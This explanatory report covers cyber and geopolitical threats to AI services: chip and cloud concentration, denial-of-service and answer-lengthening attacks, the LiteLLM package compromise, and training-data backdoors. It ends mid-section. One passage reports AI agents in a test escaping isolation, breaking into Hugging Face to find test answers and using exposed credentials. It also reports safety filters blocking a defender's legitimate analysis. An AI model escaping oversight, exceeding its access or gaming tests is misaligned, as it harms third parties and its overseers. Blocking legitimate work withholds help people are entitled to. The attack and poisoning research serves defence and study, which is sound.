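# Cyberattacks and geopolitical rivalry as threats to AI development and deployment

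## What does an AI service depend on, and what counts as an attack on it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as chatbots and coding assistants run in a small number of very large data centres, on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. This concentration exposes them to both cyberattacks and geopolitical rivalry. Attackers can flood a service with traffic until it stops responding, tamper with the model behind it, or steal the model. Rival governments can refuse to sell each other chips, cut off access to a model, or, in wartime, strike the data centres. These threats overlap because states also employ hackers, and because both saboteurs and governments restricting trade can exploit a part that has only one supplier.

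### One request, from the phone to the chip

When a person types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app sends the text over the internet to the provider's fairly ordinary web servers. Other companies' software reaches the same model through an application programming interface (API), an address where programs send requests. The servers check the account, count usage for the bill and block customers who have gone over their limit. They can fail separately from the model, so a login failure can leave users unable to reach a model that is still working.

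The request travels from the interface to a cloud region, which Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues define in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* as a physical hub that hosts specialised hardware. Cloud companies usually divide a region into several availability zones. Each zone is a separate group of data centres with its own power and cooling, designed to fail independently of the others. A customer that runs copies of its service in two zones can keep the service running if a fire or a broken transformer shuts one of them down. This gives weaker protection against threats that affect every zone at once, such as a fault in the software that manages the whole region or a war in the country where the zones are located.

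Inside the data centre, the request reaches the accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Their memory holds the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Running the finished model on a request is called inference. The model produces its answer in small pieces, each about the length of a short word, and every piece requires another pass through the weights. A long answer therefore takes far more computing than a short one, and some attacks exploit this. The text then returns to the phone by the route the request took.

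Training uses the same sort of hardware, but thousands of accelerators work for weeks or months to adjust the weights using a huge body of data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. That capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts by the end of the year, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Users notice a failure in inference within seconds, but a failure in training delays a model they have not seen yet, so an attacker could do a good deal of damage to training before anyone outside the company heard of it.

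Who else can run a model depends on whether its developer releases the weights. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and every request goes through those servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware. An attack on the developer's servers does not stop those copies, and the developer cannot recall them. People who run the copies no longer depend on the developer, but they still need accelerators and so depend on the chip maker.

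### Who supplies each step

Customers have a real choice of AI models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, finds that rival developers have repeatedly contested the lead in model capability while prices have fallen.

The cloud layer is more concentrated. Amazon Web Services took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle came next with 4% each. Those shares cover all kinds of computing. For AI hardware alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from the big cloud companies, so a fault at Amazon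 or Microsoft can take down a chatbot even if its developer has made no mistake.

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators. In Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, Nvidia chips supplied over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves supplied much of the rest. None of these companies runs a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

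TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of a more broadly defined market in 2026, which also includes companies making chips to their own designs. Neither number is specific to AI. TrendForce's report that customers had fully booked TSMC's production lines for the chips in AI servers is perhaps more telling, because without spare capacity at the leading supplier, nobody could quickly make up for a lost factory.

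A finished accelerator also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory consists of several memory chips stacked together and placed close to the processor, so data travels only a short distance (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). Three companies make essentially all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The order may already have changed. Using Korean export statistics, the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026).

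A separate step called advanced packaging joins the memory stacks and the processor in one unit, and TSMC does close to 90% of it.

The machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon are at the top of the supply chain. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML's *Our products* calls the technology "unique to ASML".

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures these layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

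| Step | Leading supplier | Akimitsu's index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About a dozen providers share it | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (second quarter of 2026) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 |

American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Concentration rises upstream, away from the user and towards the raw inputs. The memory score is slightly out of date, since Counterpoint Research's newer market shares give about 3,900, but the rise is too steep for such corrections to matter.

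Economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from this index, because a high score can mean only that one firm is better than the rest. Akimitsu replies that each of these layers is a single step with few or no substitutes, so a high score marks a real bottleneck. That seems right for lithography and packaging. But the index makes the cloud layer look safer than it is, because it measures how many sellers a customer could have chosen from. A developer that has already built its service around one cloud company's chips and software cannot quickly move to another, however many there are.

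Akimitsu also argues that losing an input altogether is a much greater danger at a chokepoint than paying more for it. Production stops if an upstream part is missing, but even a steep rise in the part's price adds little to the final cost of the product, because the part is usually a small share of that cost.

Losing something an AI service depends on can disrupt it immediately or only after years. If ASML stopped shipping chipmaking machines tomorrow, chatbots would keep running on the chips already in data centres, and the shortage would build up over years. If a cloud region loses power, its customers notice at once, but engineers may restore it by the evening.

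Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships between some 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents, and found a network with loops rather than a simple chain. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and also rents data-centre capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Such loops make it hard to predict who will suffer when one company fails. Cen and colleagues caution that their map has gaps because public documents leave out private deals. A customer tracing its own dependencies will usually have even less information.

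### Export licences

Because the upstream suppliers are few and sit in a handful of countries, governments can use them to put pressure on other countries. They usually do this through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain foreign buyers. The seller states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and officials approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Shipping without a required licence is an offence. The best-known example in AI is the American licensing of advanced accelerators bound for China.

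An export licence rule works only when the buyer has no other supplier. A country that restricted a product with twenty foreign makers would mostly hurt its own exporters. This is why the products with the fewest suppliers in Akimitsu's table matter so much to states. Any one country's competition law can do little about these products, since the firms are foreign or the state itself controls production.

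### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Availability means users can reach the system. Integrity means it behaves as its makers built it to, and confidentiality means its secrets are not exposed.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) surveys attacks on availability that are specific to AI. The attacker sends requests that make the model generate far more text than the task needs, or push it into a loop it cannot easily leave. The answers may be harmless and no secrets leak, but the provider pays for useless work while other customers wait.

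An attacker could compromise a coding assistant's integrity by planting doctored examples in the public code from which it learns. The model would write sound programs, except that it would insert a particular security hole whenever a request mentioned a certain product. The service would stay up and look normal, and its users would add the vulnerable code to their own software.

A failure of confidentiality can be even harder to notice. If an intruder copies a closed model's weights, the original keeps working as before, but somebody else can now run the model too, without the developer's safeguards. Unlike a loss of availability, which users notice at once, tampering and theft can go unnoticed, so a shortage of reported cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

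All three examples are attacks *on* an AI system, which differ from attacks that *use* AI. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write convincing fake emails to a bank's customers has attacked the bank, and the chatbot still works as usual. The two categories overlap when someone uses AI to break into an AI developer. They also overlap in a technique that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which an attacker slips extra work into the reasoning of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), so that the agent does the attacker's computing while seeming to do its owner's.

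### Four reasons why a service stops

Even a plain loss of availability need not be an attack. It has four broad causes.

Accidents, including unexpected popularity, are the most common cause of disruption to AI services. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model, users rushed to it, and each answer needed more computation than the company had allowed for. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting disruption as a case with no adversary. Criminals may also disrupt a service by flooding it with junk traffic and demanding money to stop. Hostile states can attack the infrastructure itself. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and forced them offline, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Finally, a government may lawfully order a provider to withdraw a model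 or stop serving certain customers, in which case the company switches off the service itself while all its machines still work.

Overloaded accelerators, a flood of junk traffic, a bombed cooling plant and a model taken out of service may all produce the same message on a user's phone, such as "Service unavailable, please try again later". The interface servers send this message when they forward a request and receive no answer, and the lack of an answer doesn't indicate the cause. Web standards include a separate code, 451, for material that is unavailable for legal reasons. A provider under a government order could use that code, write its own notice or leave the generic message in place.

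The best response to an outage depends heavily on its cause. Waiting makes sense when a service is overloaded, but is a poor response when a building has been destroyed. A second provider helps if the first has had an accident, but if both are subject to the same government, one order may apply to both.

Investigators can't always tell what caused a disruption. States sometimes work through criminal gangs, and it can take months to establish who was behind an intrusion. An order that is legal in the country that issues it can also look much like a hostile act to foreign customers who lose their service because of it.

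## How can attackers make an AI service slow, expensive or unreachable?

Attackers can flood an AI service, like any website, with so much traffic that real requests never get through. They can also exploit the way language models produce text by sending a few requests that each require a lot of computation. If they hide the extra computation in a customer's own software instead, the service keeps running but the customer gets a large bill.

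### Floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to one target at once. Most of them belong to people who don't know about the attack. Criminals infect poorly secured routers, cameras and other devices and control them together as a botnet. Some attacks fill the target's internet connection, while others imitate ordinary visitors until the web servers run out of capacity. Attackers can also multiply their traffic by sending small queries to public servers with the victim's address as the sender, so that the much larger replies go to the victim.

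A flood of traffic hits the web servers in front of the model, not the model itself. The accelerators that run the model may sit idle while users see an error message.

Fairly small floods of traffic can do damage. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against these attacks, reports that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website and 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. It stopped 935 attacks of at least 1 terabit per second in the first half of 2026. About 90% of network-level attacks ended within ten minutes, too quickly for a person to respond, although recovery can take hours. Cloudflare's network can carry 500 terabits per second, far more than the largest floods, so volume alone is a much smaller threat to a provider with this kind of automatic protection. Floods that resemble traffic from ordinary visitors are harder to filter.

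### ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

The best-documented case at an AI company began on 7 November 2023, when ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface started to fail. OpenAI had just announced new products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that demand for them was the cause. The failures grew worse on 8 November, and the main ChatGPT outage lasted about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. But on its status page, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI then blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack".

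A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the attack on ChatGPT, but OpenAI named no attacker and Bloomberg could not verify the claim (Insurance Journal, 2023). The group claimed to be attacking ChatGPT again in December 2023. Some experts suspected it of being a front for the pro-Russian group Killnet, according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023). That theory has looked weaker since October 2024, when American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running Anonymous Sudan.

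On 27 January 2025, as its app rose to the top of the download charts, DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily restricted new registrations. It did not say what kind of attacks they were or who was behind them. Researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin reported seeing DDoS traffic aimed at DeepSeek around that time. But DeepSeek was also short of computing power for its new users, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disruption the attackers caused.

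Both companies had record demand when the trouble started. A sudden surge of real users looks much like a flood of attack traffic, and when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers mistook legitimate traffic for an attack.

### Attacks in 2026

No AI provider appears to have publicly confirmed a comparable DDoS attack in 2026, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because companies often don't explain their outages. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on 3 September, for example, their providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Outages are also now too common for one to suggest an attack by itself. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's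 *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

Cloudflare saw DDoS attacks on AI companies jump by 347% in September 2025, according to *AI firms under fire as DDoS attacks surge amid global scrutiny* (Solano, 2025). Without a starting number, we can't tell how many attacks there were, and Cloudflare's figures usually count attacks that it stopped. In Cloudflare's report for July to September 2026, media companies were the most frequent target. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the previous quarter to 251, possibly because police had dismantled four large botnets earlier in the year.

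DDoS attacks increase during war. Within 72 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, security researchers recorded 149 claims of DDoS attacks by political hackers against 110 organisations, nearly half of them government bodies. These claims can be unreliable. When the social network Bluesky confirmed a DDoS attack in 2026, a self-described pro-Iranian group called 313 Team took credit, but nobody independently verified the group's claim. SecurityWeek notes that such groups are often a cover for government agencies and have made exaggerated or false claims before.

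On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

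Neither warning, as reported, singles out AI providers as targets. The warnings involve AI companies mainly because attackers misuse their products, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes for its own model, Claude. The attack on OpenAI that made headlines that autumn was an attempt to copy its models, not to flood its servers, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Cheaper and more persistent attacks still threaten AI providers, because they have the same kinds of web servers and login systems as other online services.

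### Why a few long answers can crowd out many short ones

A resource-exhaustion attack needs far less traffic than a flooding attack, because an AI provider's costs depend on how much text its models generate. A model processes the whole request in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token, or small piece of text, in its answer, so an answer forty times as long takes roughly forty times as much work. The accelerator also stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. As the answer grows, these results take up more of the memory that could have served other users.

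Suppose a cluster of accelerators produces 1,000,000 tokens a second and a normal answer takes 500 tokens. The cluster can serve 2,000 answers a second. Now suppose that 5% of requests run to 20,000 tokens. The average answer takes

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,475 tokens,

and capacity falls to about 678 answers a second. Honest users get 644 of those, less than a third of what they had before. The attacker's 34 requests a second, which no traffic filter would notice, take up 68% of the cluster's output. The real loss would probably be larger, because the example leaves out the extra memory that long answers need.

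### How an input can prolong an answer

A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker. The wording of a request affects how likely the marker is to come next at each step, so an attacker looks for inputs that keep that probability low for as long as possible. Zhang and colleagues call useless extra work on the task "overthinking" and a slide into endless loops "unbounded drift".

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, overthink even when nobody is attacking them. They sometimes produce pages of redundant reasoning about a sum as simple as 2 + 3. (Poisoned training data can build the same weakness into a model on purpose.)

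In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker can delay the end marker. They trained a program by trial and error to produce short openings that kept Phi-3, a small open-weight model, writing. Its answers averaged 2.7 times the length of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In 46% of trials, it was still writing when it reached the experiment's limit.

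*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that targets reasoning directly. The attacker pushes a model into opening its answer with a phrase that expresses doubt, and the model then tends to recheck its work repeatedly. On primary-school maths problems, answers grew up to 31.5 times longer when the researchers had the model's weights, and up to 18.5 times longer when they could only send it queries. A typical attack would have a smaller effect. The gap suggests that attacks are easier to design against open-weight models, although the attacker still needs to find a service that runs the same model.

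### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether secrecy protects closed models, using a program whose only information about the target is the length of its answers. The program sends a short prompt, measures the answer, and uses the result to choose prompts that should produce longer answers. There are too many possible prompts to search directly, so the program searches a much smaller mathematical space and converts each candidate back into text.

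Li and colleagues tested this method on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 and one from OpenAI. It produced longer answers than four older methods on seven of them. On the eighth, Llama 3.2, it failed to do so only when the search budget was very small. Finding a prompt that made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer longer than 4,000 tokens cost about ten cents.

Li and colleagues ran all their overload tests on private servers at their university, where delays rose as much as 100-fold and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. They sent commercial services only a limited number of ordinary-looking queries, although the paper's abstract reads as if the attack had cut those services' throughput to 1%. One of the university servers had four ageing gaming graphics cards and ran a small model. Ten requests a minute were enough to overload it, because each kept it busy for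 about four minutes and the work piled up. After about 80 requests it ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

A commercial provider has thousands of far better chips, so one account could not do this. The cluster in the example above would lose two thirds of its capacity to about 200 accounts each sending ten long requests a minute, which a determined attacker could probably arrange. But at the price Li and colleagues list for DeepSeek R1, $2.15 per million tokens, those requests would cost the attacker over $5,000 an hour, and the provider would arguably gain from the attack. Free accounts, flat-rate subscriptions and stolen logins are a greater threat to providers.

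The attack also has to be tailored to the target model. Prompts designed for one model mostly failed on others, except on models trained on the same DeepSeek material. A provider that updates its model may therefore break the attacker's existing prompts, and results on models from mid-2025 may not apply to today's much stronger ones.

### Denial of wallet

Businesses increasingly use AI agents, which call outside tools such as a document search. The agent's software usually keeps each result in the conversation, and the provider charges for the model to process the whole conversation again at every step. An attacker who controls one of those tools can return padded results that give the agent a reason to ask for more, so the victim pays for the same padding repeatedly. Security researchers call this "denial of wallet".

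Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for how the bill grows. If the conversation starts with P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls to the model process

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens of input in total. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty calls process 210,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the bill. The attacker needs neither the victim's password nor any access to the victim's computers, only control over what a tool sends back.

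In 243 test runs across six families of models, the worst session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call contained. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. A single attack would do little financial harm, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would notice the expense.

The comparison is also rough because the attack and normal sessions had different tasks. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues held the number of steps at four, the simplest attack raised costs by only 25% to 31%. Most of the damage comes from making the agent run for longer, and some agents stopped early. All nine runs of the simplest attack on one Llama model ended within two steps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also cite a more realistic test by other researchers, in which a malicious add-on for the agent OpenClaw multiplied token use by about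 six or seven.

Agents often need old tool results, and when the software deleted these as a defence, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the software replaced old results with short summaries instead, agents completed 10 or 11, depending on the provider. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also limited the size of the conversation, its growth, the number of repeated calls and the total spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay test, though recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defence as a live attacker would. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 normal four-step tasks finish.

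Few developers have built in such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the code of 95 public projects that connect agents to tools. They found a working safeguard of any of the four types in only 17, and just one project limited cost. A spending limit also has a drawback, because an attacker can make the agent unavailable by using up its budget.

### What the defences cost honest users

Providers commonly limit how many requests an account may send each minute, but this does little against resource exhaustion, since ThinkTrap was designed to stay within such limits. Limiting tokens works better because token counts measure the work the service does. If each account in the example could use only 20,000 tokens a minute, the attacker would need about 2,000 accounts instead of 200. However, the limit would also restrict an honest programmer whose agent writes long programs all day.

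In theory, capping the length of answers also helps. In the example, a cap of 2,000 tokens would restore capacity to about 1,740 answers a second. But when Li and colleagues tested caps on their small server, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and even with a cap of 256 the service slowed down badly. Only a cap of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, kept it stable. A large cluster could probably stay stable with a much higher cap, but any cap low enough to help will cut short some long proofs or reports that people need.

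Li and colleagues had more success with a scheduler that makes long requests take turns. Each request may produce a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before it goes to the back of the queue. This kept a larger server running under attack from a single user. However, it often interrupted long legitimate tasks, such as mathematical problems, and made them take longer. Several attackers working together could still clog the queue.

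Anomaly detection is meant to identify attacks so that defenses don't affect honest users. Li and colleagues tested a simple version that stops an answer when it repeats itself too often. The server survived several dozen attack prompts but then collapsed, because the long answers varied enough to escape detection. Checking every answer also slowed the service from the start.

Other filters examine the request before it reaches the model. A common type looks for unnatural strings of words, which catches gibberish but misses attacks written in fluent language. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) scored filters on a scale where 100 means catching every attack and blocking no honest request. The common type scored 96 or more on two kinds of gibberish attack but only 37 on fluent ones. The paper's own filter, also called SHIELD, compares each request with known attacks and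 then has a second language model judge the rest. It scored 95 or more on all four kinds of attack tested. The tests used Llama 2, an old model, as the target, so the scores may overstate how well SHIELD works.

SHIELD's comparison with known attacks takes about a tenth of a second, but the second model takes 1.6 seconds, and a legitimate request has to pass every check. Attackers can also try to exhaust the second model's resources, so Sivaroopan and colleagues keep its answers short. They also set the comparison cautiously to avoid turning away legitimate users, and accept that it will miss some attacks. At 2,000 requests a second, a filter that wrongly refused one legitimate request in a thousand would turn away over 170,000 a day.

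## How can tampered software or training data damage many AI systems at once?

An attacker who tampers with software or training data that many AI developers share can harm all of their products at once, whereas overloading a service harms only that service's users.

AI developers rely on much of the same software, models and data. They build their products with free software libraries from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Many start from a model published by someone else on Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models, according to Hive Security. Those who train their own models need huge amounts of web text and often get it from the same public archive, Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one well-known open training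 dataset and all of them in two others. Nobody can read all this material, so developers mostly trust it because everyone else uses it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). It is an attractive target because computers that run it usually hold access keys for several AI providers.

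The attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security holes, on 19 March 2026, and then moved on to several other packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated system that tests and publishes its new versions, and had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so the system could run the tampered one. Every step of the process shared one environment, so the tampered scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, as LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The credentials were long-lived, so the attackers did not have to use them immediately.

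At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, and a second one soon after. The malicious code in the first ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the library, but installing the second was enough to set it off, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. The code collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. It then sent them to the attackers.

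People noticed the attack because a bug made the attackers' code start copies of itself endlessly until the computer crashed. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug the theft might have continued undetected.

PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff say the package was available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because it runs the registry and published a timeline. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, compared with the 40,000 reported in early coverage such as InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). The number of victims must be lower, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

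If a victim publishes a library, attackers can use the stolen credentials to tamper with it and steal from its users too. On 27 March, malicious versions of another library, Telnyx, appeared on PyPI as part of the same campaign. Stolen cloud credentials might also give an intruder access to a developer's model weights.

### What pinning, waiting and signing would have done

At its usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have had around 260,000 installs while the malicious versions were available. A little under half of them fetched the newest version automatically. Most of the others were "pinned" to a specific older version. A good lock file records both the pinned version and a checksum, a fingerprint of the package's contents that lets the installer reject an altered file. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, pinned its components and was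 unaffected, according to the company's notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. But pinning also leaves old security holes in place until someone updates, and anyone who updated on the morning of 24 March could have pinned a malicious version.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version less than, for example, three days old. This would have kept developers from installing the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, which PyPI blocked within four hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless developers make an exception for them. It also depends on someone finding the malware during the wait, which might have taken more than three days if the LiteLLM attackers had written better code.

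Signing helps users tell where a package came from. PyPI can replace long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly, and can attach a signed record of the process that built each release. If an attacker uploads a package by some other route, it lacks the usual record, which should warn anyone who checks. But if the attacker changes the code before the official build, the malicious package gets a valid signature. LiteLLM has since begun adopting short-lived credentials and signing, and separates the security scan from the step that publishes new versions.

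### The breach of Hugging Face

Downloading a model can be as risky as installing a library, because the download may contain program code as well as weights. In one case, somebody copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model onto a fake page on Hugging Face. The page rose to the top of the site's trending list and drew about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to Hive Security. The download included a program that stole information from Windows computers.

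In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. The agent entered through the system for processing datasets and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and confirmed that its published software was clean.

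Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI first wrote that its models had taken the answers from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later clarified that network restrictions had kept the agent out of the main database, but that it had reached an internal one containing five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident. Modal Labs, another technology company, also reported access by the agent, according to Fortune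 (2026).

The breach apparently corrupted no models. But the agent was looking for test answers, so we don't know whether an intruder with other aims could have altered the public files. If an intruder had replaced a popular model, the tampered copy would have gone to everyone who downloaded it afterward, including unmonitored automated systems. Hugging Face still advised its users to replace their access tokens, so the breach created work for developers outside the company.

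The investigation also revealed a dependence on commercial AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

Developers can guard against a compromised repository by pinning an exact version of a model and keeping their own copy. They can also insist on file formats that store numbers and no program code. These measures don't help if the numbers themselves encode a harmful behaviour, which an attacker can cause by tampering with the training data.

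### 250 poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker publishes material hoping that a developer will collect it and train a model on it. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears in the model's input. Ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

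The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document began with an extract from a normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

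The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and the trigger raised it by over 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

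These results have important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, useful mainly for making a model fail on a chosen topic. The largest model tested was small compared with commercial ones. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past any filters. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

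### Do more harmful backdoors need more documents?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing but stated that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

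When poisoned examples made up 0.1% of the data, the backdoor remained after all the later training. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the harmful command in about half of attempts. It did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The attack worked better on larger models, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

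But 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five models that Hu and colleagues trained that way. With 2,500, one model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing a rare string of symbols. So 250 documents seem to be enough for simple behaviours, but not for backdoors in general.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor's success depends only on the number of poisoned documents. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this idea for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Hu and colleagues' results fit the idea less well. Their 50,000 documents with the rare trigger produced a success rate of 20.8% in a model trained on 40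 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. These were single runs, and their other results varied a lot from run to run, so chance may explain some of the gap.

### Getting poison past the filters

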